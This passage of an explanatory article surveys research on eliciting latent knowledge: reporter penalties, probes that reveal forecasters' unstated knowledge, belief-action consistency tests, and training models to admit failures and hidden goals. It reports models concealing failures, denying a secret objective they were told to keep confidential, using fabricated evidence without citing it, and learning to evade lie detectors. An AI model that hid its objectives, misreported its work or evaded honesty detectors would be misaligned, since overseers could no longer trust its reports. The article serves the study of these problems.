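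The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related idea from a contest to solve the problem. A human simulator tends to give the same answer whenever the videos look the same, so the developer could reward answers that vary more. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the video. Its answers would vary more without being any more honest, much like those of the forecaster that passes every consistency check by committing to one randomly chosen future.

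### Penalties on how the reporter works

All of these methods depend only on the reporter's answers. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that depend on the reporter's internal workings. Such penalties would favour one of two reporters that give the same answers, which would break the indifference premise.

One option is to penalize complexity, because a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes learning that dictionary as the core difficulty. The argument for the penalty weakens as the predictor grows. If the predictor models individual atoms, translating its conclusions into "the diamond is in the room" may be very complicated, while the model of a person stays the same size.

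"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes penalizing computation as more promising, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. But it is difficult to find training questions hard enough that simulating a person takes more computation than translating. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### What forecasters' activations reveal

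Developers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and leaves the model unchanged. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast would be correct.

The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers open-ended questions about the news and states its confidence. It was overconfident. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The next table compares stated confidence with the probes. Ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

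| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the result is weak evidence that the model had knowledge it didn't state. A developer might have got much of the gain by using past outcomes to adjust the stated numbers. In a separate test on mathematics, the researchers adjusted the confidence of a model trained to be calibrated, and its calibration error was slightly lower than the probe's, 0.125 against 0.143. The evidence of hidden knowledge is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, because its probe also ranked answers better after the researchers removed responses that revealed the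 answer or a probability early. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the gain in ranking was no longer statistically significant after a similar check.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its forecast. They removed one news article at a time from the prompt, which moved the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 cases. In 107 of these cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, but the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107. The reasoning disclosed the influence more often when the researchers inserted a fabricated article. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

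These probes can't solve the diamond problem as they stand, because the researchers trained them on resolved outcomes. A probe trained only on the evaluator's verdicts would have the same ambiguity as any other reporter. It could learn to read either what the camera will show or where the diamond is, since a predictor that forecasts the video must represent both. Calibration also got worse on questions from a different source. The Eternis-Forecaster probe's error rose to 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, still below the 0.178 for stated confidence.

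Using such a detector to label training data also risks teaching the model to evade the detector rather than to be honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that the outcome depends on the detector's accuracy, how freely the model explores and how strongly training holds it to its starting behaviour.

### Comparing stated beliefs with actions

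A developer without access to activations can check whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. Suppose a medical model gives 300 patients a 0.3 chance of having a disease, and 90 of them have it, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. When asked separately for a decision, it diagnoses the disease in 100 of these patients, of whom 50 have it, and rules it out in the other 200, of whom 40 have it. Its decisions distinguish patients who are more likely to have the disease from those who are less likely, even though it gave them all the same probability.

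Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, built a test on the idea that once we know an agent's belief, its action should tell us nothing more about the patient. This holds for any agent that roughly maximizes a goal that depends only on its action and the patient's true condition. The agent should also shift toward making the diagnosis as its stated probability of the condition rises. They asked for probabilities and actions in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other.

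They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5–6% for the GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama failed on fever.

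The first test needs the patients' true conditions, so it can't replace the ground truth. Yamin and colleagues also say that passing wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. An AI would pass the second test if it said the diamond was safe and then acted as if it were, regardless of what it had worked out about the camera.

### Training models to admit failures and hidden goals

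Some researchers train models directly to report on themselves. Their results show which habits a model acquires when the reward leaves the choice open, a case where the impossibility theorem establishes only what the model may do.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on puzzles in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. The model first learned from examples that included admissions of failure. It then went through reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker based the reward only on whether the solution worked. Across 20 training runs, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In the most extreme of eight further tests, they saved one half-trained model and continued its training ten times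 with different random choices. The ten resulting versions admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

This is close to indifference in practice. The reward was the same whether the model admitted a failure or concealed it, so small accidents of training determined which it did. The use of an unrelated phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when nothing determined it. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs ended up following the rule perfectly. They also made admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behaviour after a failure, although this lowered the small model's success rate.

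Other training shows the model the honest answer explicitly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used no reward. They wrote 770 short conversations in which GPT-4.1 answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could label every admission. They then gave the model a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the higher cost, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

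The original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted having one, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. The score on an accuracy measure that combines detections with false alarms rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the objective.

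That is encouraging evidence of generalization, since none of the 770 examples involved secret objectives. But the model only had to repeat an instruction in its prompt. A harder test would be to report something about the world that it had inferred rather than read.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest behaviour in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches off while the main model does its task. Training the adapter therefore can't change how the main model does that task. But the adapter can learn only from reports that someone could label as honest.

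In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) were motivated by the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and tried to make use of the evaluator's flaws. Each training prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator than any used in training and hopes the model will answer accordingly.

In the main test of accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's sum was right. When the sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. The prompt stated the value of s, the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the prompt stated a suggestibility of zero, which never occurred in training, the model agreed with 21.6% of incorrect sums, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without suggestibility stated in its prompts. Overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

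The reward came from a program that had access to every sum, and honest answers already received a higher reward whenever s was below 1. The model therefore had to extend a pattern that included honest answers, which is easier than inferring honesty from an evaluator who is always fooled. A second experiment came closer to that case by training Llama-3.1-8B only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asking it for unbiased ones. An AI grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% without the labels, but the model had scored 82.0% before any training on slanted articles.

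The results on sums also varied sharply between training runs. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the description of the evaluator, while in the other three it kept its original habit of agreeing. The researchers could tell the two groups apart because they knew the correct sums.
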